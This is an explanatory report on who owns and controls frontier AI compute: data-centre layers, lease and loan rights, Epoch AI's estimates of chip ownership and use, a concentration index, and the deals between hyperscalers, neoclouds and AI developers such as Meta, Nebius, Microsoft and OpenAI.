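# Ownership and Control of Frontier AI Compute

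## The layers of an AI data centre and the rights that come with each

Frontier AI compute is the stock of chips, buildings and electrical power that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. *Compute* means computing capacity, which people measure in chips, operations per second or electrical power, so "a 200-megawatt campus" describes an amount of compute as well as a place. The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars, and the companies that control them strongly influence who can build frontier AI and on what terms.

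A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some developers own few of the chips they use. They rent the rest from a *hyperscaler*, one of the largest operators of data centres (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle), or from a *neocloud*, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. A neocloud may own little besides the chips. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, leased essentially all of its 49 data centres at the end of March 2026, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*.

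The big cloud companies used to own and run most of their data centres themselves, so the same company managed the building and the computing inside it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes how they now mix their own sites with leases, joint ventures and specialist developers. A news story that a company "is building" a gigawatt of capacity may therefore mean that it owns the whole site, rents a building and fills it with its own machines, or has bought time on somebody else's machines. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) suggests asking which layer each company in such a story owns.

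### From the land up to the user

The bottom layer is land with electricity. A developer buys or leases the land, obtains the permits, and pays for a substation and a connection to the high-voltage grid. It makes money by leasing or selling the site once power is available. The local utility, which owns the lines, usually supplies the electricity and charges for what the site uses. A 200-megawatt campus uses about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra power infrastructure for a campus of that size costs roughly $0.4 billion. That is a small part of the total cost, but permits and a grid connection can take several years, so a site that already has power can be worth far more than the equipment on it.

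The next layer is the building, including its cooling and internal wiring. Global Data Center Hub compares it to an unfurnished flat, where the landlord owns the walls and plumbing and the tenant brings the furniture. The landlord pays for construction and earns rent over a long lease. The property firm JLL expected construction costs to average $11.3 million per megawatt worldwide in 2026, excluding computers. Lenders want to know who will pay the rent before they fund a building. An *anchor tenant*, the main or only customer, makes a site financeable by signing a long lease. Meta is the anchor tenant, and the only tenant, at the Hyperion campus.

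Older data centres often cannot house new AI chips. A traditional rack of servers drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, and air could cool it. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 142 kilowatts and needs liquid coolant piped to the processors. Nvidia also plans to switch to 800-volt direct current from 2027. Whoever decides the power and cooling design therefore also decides, years ahead, which chips a tenant can install.

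Most of the money goes into the chips and the network that connects them. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment. It holds around 1,170 GB300 racks with 72 chips each, or about 84,000 chips. Their owner either uses them or rents them out, and has to earn back the price before newer chips make them unattractive.

Chips differ widely in speed, so simply counting them can mislead. Analysts often convert counts to *H100-equivalents*, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3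 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit is based on theoretical peak speed, it does not measure how much useful work operators get from their chips.

The *operator* is the company that runs a data centre or chip cluster day to day, whoever owns it. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud, operates clusters in its own buildings and in other companies' buildings. An operator pays for staff, software, repairs and usually power, and charges customers for chip-hours or for a block of reserved capacity. Its customers mostly have *remote access*, which means they use the chips over a network without taking possession of them. A start-up in Paris that trains a model on machines in New Jersey has remote access to them.

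The final user, an AI developer, may own none of the building or the equipment in it. Such a developer pays for capacity and earns its income from subscriptions and from businesses that build on its models. It owns the software, most importantly the trained model, which is stored on another company's hardware.

### Who owns and who decides

Ownership means legal title to an asset. The owner can sell it and keeps what it earns after paying lenders and suppliers. Control is the power to decide how the asset is used. A landlord who has let a building on a fifteen-year lease still owns it but may have no say in which machines go into it.

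Most of the control over an AI data centre comes from seven rights, which companies usually write into different contracts. The table shows only common practice. No two contracts for AI data centres look quite the same, according to The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power*.

| Right | Contract that usually grants it | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
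| Design the site | Development agreement, or a lease for a building made to order | The developer, to the anchor tenant's specification |
| Run it day to day | Operating or management agreement | The operator |
| Decide whose work runs on the chips | Capacity or cloud service contract | The chip owner, until it promises the capacity to a customer |
| Shut a customer out | Suspension and acceptable-use clauses of the service contract | The operator |
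| End the contract | Termination and renewal clauses of the lease or service contract | Either side after a serious breach; a tenant also at agreed dates |
| Sell the asset | Title or purchase contract, within limits set by partners, tenants and lenders | The owner, often with someone else's consent |
| Take over after a default | Loan agreement, with a pledge of assets or shares | The lenders |

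Some of these rights take effect much faster than others, though they look alike on paper. An operator can cancel a customer's login credentials in minutes and argue about the suspension clause afterwards. To remove a tenant's machines from the building, a landlord has to declare a default, wait out a notice period and perhaps go to court. So the company that runs the chips often has more immediate power over an AI developer than the company that owns the land.

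The right to sell becomes complicated when there are several owners. In a *joint venture*, two or more partners own a company together and share its costs, returns and decisions on agreed terms. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl own the Hyperion campus this way, with Blue Owl holding 80 per cent. The size of a partner's stake does not determine how much say it has, because the partners can reserve particular decisions for one of them or require that all agree.

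A lender's right to take over comes from a loan, often made to a *special-purpose vehicle*, a company set up to hold one asset and the debt raised against it, legally separate from its sponsors. Nebius (2026) borrowed about $775 million in July through two such companies, Nebius Compute II LLC in Delaware and Nebius Compute II Oy in Finland. The loan was secured on a set of working chips and a contract with a customer that Nebius did not name. The borrowers pledged nearly all their assets, The Energy Mag reported, and the lenders also hold a pledge over the shares in the borrowing companies. The share pledge is more useful because a lender that seizes the company gets both the chips and the customer contract that brings in revenue, while one that seizes only the chips has to sell them.

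The loan also requires the borrowers' cash flow to stay at or above 1.15 times the debt payments due, so lenders can act while money is still coming in. Nebius has not guaranteed the whole debt, but it is liable for specified "bad acts" by the borrowers and for certain work by its other subsidiaries, which manage the equipment and provide the space for it. The lenders evidently want Nebius to keep running the machines, since the banks can't do it themselves.

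Other contracts move losses from one company to another without transferring any asset. Under a *take-or-pay* contract, the customer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer that commits to $100 million a year but needs only $60 million's worth still pays $100 million. A *residual value guarantee* is a promise to pay the owner, up to a cap, if the asset is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. Meta gave one for Hyperion. A *credit backstop* is a third party's promise to cover payments that a tenant or borrower fails to make. Google has given one for the leases on Anthropic's data centre in Kentucky. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, points out that such a promise can also secure rights to the capacity, which gives the guarantor some control as well as risk.

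### Meta's agreement with Nebius

On 16 March 2026, Nebius (2026) announced that it would supply Meta with $12 billion of dedicated computing capacity over five years, starting in early 2027. The machines will be in several locations and will use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform at the time of the announcement.

Nebius did not name those locations in its announcement, so the landlord behind Meta's capacity could be Nebius or a company that neither party has mentioned. Nebius builds some of its own sites. In a May 2026 earnings call that MarketBeat (2026) transcribed, its co-founder Arkady Volozh announced a 1.2-gigawatt site in Pennsylvania, the second gigawatt-scale site that Nebius owns in the United States. Nebius also leases space in other companies' data centres and has partnerships in which an outside owner provides the building and the power. Nothing in the announced terms gives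 Meta a stake in the sites.

The chips almost certainly belong to Nebius or to a subsidiary. Nebius is selling capacity, and in the same month it raised $4.34 billion from convertible notes, partly to buy chips. When it announced the July loan, it said it could use its Meta and Microsoft contracts to raise more money on similar terms. If it borrows against the Meta contract in the same way, a group of banks will hold a claim on the machines that run Meta's work.

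Meta gets the use of the machines. "Dedicated" means that Nebius reserves them for Meta, so Meta decides what to run on them and need not share them with other customers. Meta cannot sell the chips or borrow against them because it does not own them, and it cannot send its own engineers to run the site unless the contract allows it. The announcement contains no terms on early termination, transfer of the capacity to someone else, or a default by Nebius. The strength of Meta's position in a crisis would depend on those terms.

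A delay would be a milder test of Meta's agreement with Nebius. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported in November that late data centres were holding Nebius back in a quarter when its revenue rose 571 per cent. Meta's capacity is not due until 2027, so these delays do not breach the agreement. But if Nebius delivers late, Meta has no building or chips of its own under this agreement to use instead, only whatever compensation the contract provides. If Meta had rented an empty building and bought the chips itself, it would have carried more of the cost but kept control of everything from the racks upwards.

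Meta also committed to buy up to $15 billion of additional capacity in certain future Nebius clusters, which brings the possible total to about $27 billion. Nebius intends to offer this capacity to other customers first and sell Meta what remains, which makes Meta a buyer of last resort. Meta could owe anywhere from nothing to the full $15 billion, depending on how much other customers buy, so it has reserved only the $12 billion of capacity in the other part of the deal. The additional commitment lets Nebius order chips knowing that someone will pay for them.

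### Why companies split the layers

The most obvious reason is cost. Scaled up from the 200-megawatt example, a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $41 billion. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the five hyperscalers (counting Google's parent, Alphabet) put over $400 billion into capital spending in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they had spent five years earlier. He projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash their operations bring in for the first time. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had already forecast in January a shift from operating cash to debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks).

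Chips also age faster than buildings, so the two suit different investors. Nebius's July loan against chips falls due in October 2030, a little over four years after signing, while the bonds that financed the Hyperion campus run until 2049. The length of the customer's contract probably explains part of the difference. An insurer or infrastructure fund that wants steady rent for twenty years can own the building and leave the risk of outdated hardware to someone else. Aircraft leasing works on a similar principle, but an airliner keeps its value much longer than an AI chip.

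Leasing also affects when a company's obligations appear on its balance sheet. A company that builds a campus with borrowed money reports the debt, and investors and rating agencies react to it. A company that signs a lease on a campus still under construction generally does not report the liability until the lease begins, even though it has already committed to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets. He argues that Meta accepts a higher borrowing cost at Hyperion because the stock market values it as a software company, and heavy visible debt would threaten that valuation. This is his interpretation of Meta's motive, though the figures are consistent with it.

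Credit was another reason for frontier developers to leave ownership to others. In March 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh judged that they could not have supported financing on this scale alone. A developer that contracts with a hyperscaler in effect relies on the hyperscaler's credit standing as well as its chips.

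## Measured shares: who owns AI chips and who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on other companies' machines, so a ranking of chip owners looks quite different from a ranking of chip users. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own or use. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, which published datasets on owners in April 2026 and on users in September. Both involve a good deal of inference.

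### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI starts with *AI Chip Sales*, which covers the five largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue came from each chip model, then divides by the model's estimated price to get the number of chips sold. For example, if a model brought in $30 billion in a quarter at about $30,000 per chip, Nvidia sold about a million of them.

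The next step is to assign the chips to buyers. This is easy for chips that companies design for themselves. Through 2025, all of Google's TPUs go to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips go to Amazon. Nvidia's sales are harder to divide among its customers. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. It estimates that for most of 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta 13 per cent, Amazon and Google 9 per cent each, and Oracle 7 to 8 per cent.

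Those are shares of spending, and a hyperscaler's dollar buys more chips because hyperscalers pay roughly 5 to 10 per cent less per server than smaller buyers. Epoch makes a small correction for this. If buyers with half the market get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys (1 − 0.5*d*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies, which is between 1.03 and 1.06 times as many.

Epoch estimates CoreWeave's chip count from its reported electrical capacity, which was 850 megawatts of active power at the end of 2025. Epoch divides the reported capacity by the power that each kind of chip needs, then adds chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet plugged in. The total is about 852,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates about 550,000 H100-equivalents for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by adding up the known capacity of two sites in Memphis.

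Epoch then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by peak speed, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so each Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed by early 2026 therefore equal about 920,000 H100s. Epoch considers such conversions most accurate for training models, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck. Other work can depend more on how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory.

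Almost every input is uncertain, so Epoch runs simulations that repeatedly draw a value for each input from a plausible range and calculate the result. Epoch reports the median and a range that excludes the lowest and highest 5 per cent of results. Its median estimate for Google's fleet is 4.98 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 4.25 to 5.85 million.

Such a range covers only the errors the modellers thought of. In January 2026 Epoch AI (2026) raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36 per cent after experts commented on its assumptions. In March it cut its Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed better figures. New data could easily move a company's estimated share by a few percentage points.

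### Five companies with 71 per cent

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of around 20 million, consistent with Epoch's sales data. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle below come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported on Epoch's dataset. The percentages are rounded, and the last row is the remainder.

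| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese buyers, excluding smuggled chips | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
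| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | about 17% |

Some sources give lower figures for the same five companies. Network World wrote "more than 60%" a few days after the dataset's launch, and Epoch AI wrote "about two-thirds" on its Substack. Most of the difference comes from an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April. The dataset had counted about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once in Oracle's total and once in the "Other" category. The correction lowered the overall total from 21 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, which raised the share held by the five companies, who had roughly 14.2 million, from 68 to 71 per cent. The launch post now gives "over 70%". All these figures describe the end of 2025, so the higher figure does not mean that the companies' share grew.

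Epoch calculated the 71 per cent before finalising its data for early 2026, and there are reasons to doubt that the share has kept climbing. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Anthropic has also begun buying TPUs outright. Epoch expected it to take about a gigawatt's worth in 2026, or some 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would be equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

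Epoch AI also uses "owner" loosely to mean the company that controls the chips, so it credits a jointly owned site to the technology company involved. For instance, it attributes all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. It will treat Meta's Hyperion campus similarly, despite Blue Owl's majority stake. Epoch counts rented compute towards the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic are credited with very little. The Chinese row combines every buyer in mainland China, so it can't show whether any one of them rivals CoreWeave. The totals also omit Nvidia's unsold stock and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch believes are few by comparison.

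### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. SpaceX has bought xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
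| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These estimates vary a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts instead from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year and reaches 1.64 million, close to the main estimate. SpaceXAI's figure is also fairly solid, because nearly all of its compute sat in the two Colossus sites. (The documentation gives a median of 635,000, a trivial difference.)

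The Anthropic estimate depends heavily on a memo in which OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. At about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, this gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The memo's figure would mean Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. OpenAI could also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity, and Epoch's wide range allows for that.

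For DeepMind, Epoch starts with Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 69 per cent were operating, or about 3.4 million. It then assigns 46 per cent of those to DeepMind, because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for products such as search and advertising. The 46 per cent is mostly informed guesswork, with a range of 32 to 67 per cent. Epoch's estimate for Meta also relies on guesswork. It assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half of Meta's working chips and that Meta used most of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users.

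The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 per cent of the 20 million sold. But that compares chips in use with chips bought, and new chips can take months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share of working chips would then be 38 or 51 per cent. "About 30 per cent" is therefore fair as a share of all the chips in the world, but it understates their share of working chips. In May, Epoch thought they probably used less than half.

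Much of the remaining compute belonged to the developers' parent companies. Google and Meta together owned about 7.3 million H100-equivalents, while their AI labs used about 2.6 million. Epoch lists smaller language model developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and people working on images, video or biology as likely users of some of the rest, but has not measured their use.

Epoch's choice of which developers and chips to count also lowers the total. The five do not include any Chinese developer or the in-house AI teams at Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips might equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, in which case including them would add about two percentage points to the five developers' share of all chips sold.

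### Why their share should rise

Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hold a growing share of the world's AI compute because their compute has been growing faster than everyone else's. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. If the two companies together started with 20 per cent of the world's working compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total kept tripling, their share would grow by a third each year. It would reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five.

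Epoch offers this as an illustration and admits that two years of data cannot establish a stable trend. Later figures point the same way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. Meanwhile, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

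Spending is an imperfect measure of compute. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic may be paying a large premium for some of its capacity, but the difference in growth rates looks too big to be due to prices alone. I think the two companies' share very likely rose during 2026, though nobody has yet published an estimate of it.

Once the two companies use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes new chips. Epoch calculates that quadrupling their compute every year from that point would require capital spending to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It doubts this is possible unless AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

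All of this could happen without a change in ownership. The hyperscalers could still hold 71 per cent of the chips while two tenants use a growing share of them, leaving less for smaller users.

### How concentrated is ownership?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives larger companies disproportionate weight.

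The squared shares of the five hyperscalers in the table above add up to about 1,227 (25² + 17² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5²). CoreWeave and xAI add about 26. The other owners' contribution depends on their sizes, which Epoch does not know. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing and the index is about 1,250. A high estimate is about 1,350. It counts the Chinese buyers as a single company and "everyone else" as four companies as large as CoreWeave, which Epoch thinks is the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. Together these add about 100 points.

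Uncertainty about Google's fleet affects the result more than uncertainty about the small owners. Using the low and high ends of Epoch's range for that fleet, and adjusting the world total to match, widens the range of results to about 1,170 to 1,460.

Under the December 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Chip ownership is clearly below that threshold. Even if Microsoft and Amazon combined their fleets, the index would rise by 425 points, to about 1,700 on the central estimates.

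The index could be much higher for the market in which developers rent compute, because many of the chips counted here are unavailable to new customers. Authorities calculate the index from the sales of companies that compete for the same customers. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so a start-up looking for capacity could not rent any of Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents. About half of Google's AI compute served its cloud division, and some of that ran Google's own models. Many of the remaining chips were already committed under contracts lasting several years. A developer that needs 100,000 connected chips next spring therefore has far fewer possible suppliers than the table has owners. Calculating the index for that market would require data on uncommitted capacity, which Epoch's datasets do not contain.

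### Public, private and national shares

Companies own the great majority of AI compute, but estimates of the public sector's share are rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 large AI clusters. Companies' share of the computing power in this dataset rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities shrank. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and public laboratories tend to be more open about their machines than companies are, so the true public share is probably well below 20 per cent.

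Epoch's ownership figures support a lower number. Public owners outside China must be part of the 17 per cent that belongs to "everyone else". Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in that group, which also includes private businesses and smuggled chips. That leaves a few per cent of the world total for national laboratories, universities and government agencies. Chinese state bodies could add to this, but Epoch does not separate them from China's private companies.

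Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales, which made up about 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025, are for projects that governments outside the United States support in order to build up national AI capacity. Companies own most of these projects, so government support does not usually mean government ownership.

Seven American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) together own about 78 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chinese buyers own just over 5 per cent through legal imports and domestic production. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one based on indictments and reports about chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on the number and size of dealers inside China. Adding the median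 would raise China's share to about 9 per cent but leave the world total unchanged, because Epoch had already counted those chips among Nvidia's sales.

Epoch's ownership data do not show where the chips are. In the clusters that Pilz and colleagues studied, about 75 per cent of computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, with the same gaps in coverage. American hyperscalers often build abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips it rents in Malaysia, those chips do not count towards China's share by either owner or location.

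## Google, Microsoft and Amazon: cloud companies that own their fleets

In the simplest ownership arrangement, one company buys the chips, runs the service and decides who gets capacity. Google is the clearest case. It designs its main AI chip, the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), operates most of the machines it owns and uses a large part of them itself. Microsoft and Amazon also own and run large fleets, but each built much of its AI capacity around one outside developer. Microsoft's was OpenAI, and for years Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it more power than owning the chips did.

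### Who gets Google's chips

Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models, shares Google's fleet with Google's other products and Google Cloud customers. Google does not publish the split. Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's share at a little under half, but cannot say which of the three uses is largest at a typical hyperscaler.

At Google, model training, cloud customers and advertising compete for the same machines. In Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that DeepMind had started its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4. Three months earlier, he had told investors that Google Cloud's revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. So at least some of the chips training Gemini 4 could have been rented to customers instead. Google also has a strong reason to use chips for advertising, because a better system for choosing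 adverts brings in money almost at once.

Microsoft has been more explicit about its order of priority. On an earnings call in January 2026, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that new capacity went first to Microsoft's own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, and then to its research teams. Azure, the cloud business that serves outside customers, got the remainder. Hood added that Azure would have grown by more than 40 per cent if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. It grew by 39 per cent, so Microsoft was knowingly giving up some cloud sales to supply its own teams.

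That order can only apply to chips that Microsoft has not already promised to someone. A customer with a signed contract for reserved capacity has a legal claim that an internal lab lacks. Alphabet had a revenue backlog (contracted sales not yet delivered) of $567.7 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Not all of that is AI compute, but the more capacity Google sells years ahead, the less it can reassign when DeepMind wants a bigger training run. The main argument inside the company is therefore likely to be about next year's chips.

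Some of Google's cloud customers are also its competitors. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Gemini, has promised minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in return for capacity. Meta also rents from Google. These deals bring Google revenue and a larger market for its TPUs, and because it owns a stake in Anthropic, it gains if Claude does well. A small developer without reserved capacity is in a much weaker position than Anthropic or Meta, because when chips run short, it competes for whatever Google's own teams and customers with large contracts leave over.

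Google has also begun selling TPUs outright. The buyers decide whose work runs on them, so Google can't reassign those chips to DeepMind, though it keeps some influence because buyers depend on it for software and the next generation of chips. Alphabet called these sales a "meaningful contributor" to revenue growth in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet's results release did not explain the increase, though TPU systems awaiting delivery would be an obvious reason.

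### What Microsoft could forbid OpenAI to do

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to make Azure its exclusive cloud provider. This spared OpenAI the cost of building data centres, but OpenAI could not accept a cheaper or faster offer from another cloud company, and it ran short of capacity whenever Microsoft did. When OpenAI wanted some of Oracle's capacity in June 2024, the three companies arranged the deal as an extension of Azure onto Oracle's machines.

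In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for additional compute if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. In March OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $11.9 billion.

A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity but still awkward for the company bound by it. A rival supplier may spend months planning a site for OpenAI, then lose the business because Microsoft decides to take it. Microsoft also learns early how much compute OpenAI wants. Azure remained the only cloud through which OpenAI could offer its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call its models, even for models trained on another supplier's chips.

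Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose). Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon, which it no longer had to offer to Microsoft first. OpenAI could now run ChatGPT and other products outside the API on any cloud, but API products it developed with other companies still had to run on Azure.

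The API restriction ended in April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced terms that let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products appear there first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Amazon announced that it would offer OpenAI's models within days.

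Microsoft owned its chips throughout these changes, but it lost the power to stop OpenAI from using anyone else's. The $250 billion commitment guarantees Microsoft a great deal of revenue, but OpenAI can also spend as much as it likes with other suppliers. Microsoft probably gave up that power partly because capacity was short. OpenAI wanted capacity faster than Microsoft was willing to build it, and Microsoft itself was renting chips from neoclouds to serve its own customers. The licence may turn out to be the more valuable right, because it lets Microsoft run OpenAI's models on its own machines and sell the results even if OpenAI moves most of its work elsewhere.

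### Amazon's Trainium sites

Amazon never had comparable rights over Anthropic, which has used Google's chips alongside Amazon's for years. Amazon relied on investing in Anthropic, supplying it with compute, and offering Trainium, a chip designed by Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs and partly shaped by Anthropic's needs. Anthropic's engineers have worked closely with Annapurna on the hardware and the software that runs on it.

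In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, with its main site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The chips provide about as much compute as 330,000 H100s, or a little over a quarter of what Epoch estimates Anthropic was using at the end of that year. Amazon said at the time that it expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of December, which would have been more than half of Anthropic's estimated total compute.

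Amazon owns and runs these chips, so in principle it could reassign them, but this would be harder than reassigning the same number of Nvidia chips. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips first, and few have trained large models on Trainium. If Anthropic left the Indiana site, Amazon would need either a new customer willing to adapt its software or enough work from its own teams. Anthropic would have trouble replacing several hundred thousand chips at short notice, so neither company can easily end the arrangement.

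A second large customer makes Amazon less dependent on the first. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, as part of a deal in which Amazon also invested in OpenAI. If both developers can use the same generation of chips and their contracts allow it, Amazon can move capacity between them when one needs less than it reserved.

### Google's guarantees on other companies' rent

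Google also guarantees lease payments on data centres that it neither owns nor occupies, promising to cover them if the tenants default. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that these guarantees had grown from $6.5 billion to $44 billion in nine months. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter puts the maximum exposure at $43.8 billion on 30 June. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that it had reached $48.0 billion by 30 September, and that Alphabet had promised a further $27.7 billion of backstops that it had not yet signed.

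Alphabet does not name the companies involved, but landlords and people familiar with the deals have identified many of them. The Chinese financial news service 智通财经's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026) lists five sites that will house Google's TPUs for Anthropic's use:

| Site | Developer |
|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, near Buffalo, New York | TeraWulf |
| Abernathy, Texas | TeraWulf |
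| Colorado City, Texas | Cipher Digital |
| St. Francisville, Louisiana | Hut 8 |
| Sullivan County, Indiana | A joint venture of Next Frontier and Fluidstack |

TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 started as bitcoin miners, so they already had land and large grid connections. Fluidstack, a young AI cloud company, rents these sites and supplies the computing capacity to Anthropic. Bond investors had little reason to trust Fluidstack to pay ten years of rent. Google solved that problem by promising to pay if Fluidstack defaults or goes bankrupt. The projects raised more than $15 billion from bonds in the nine months to June 2026, with a Google guarantee in every financing.

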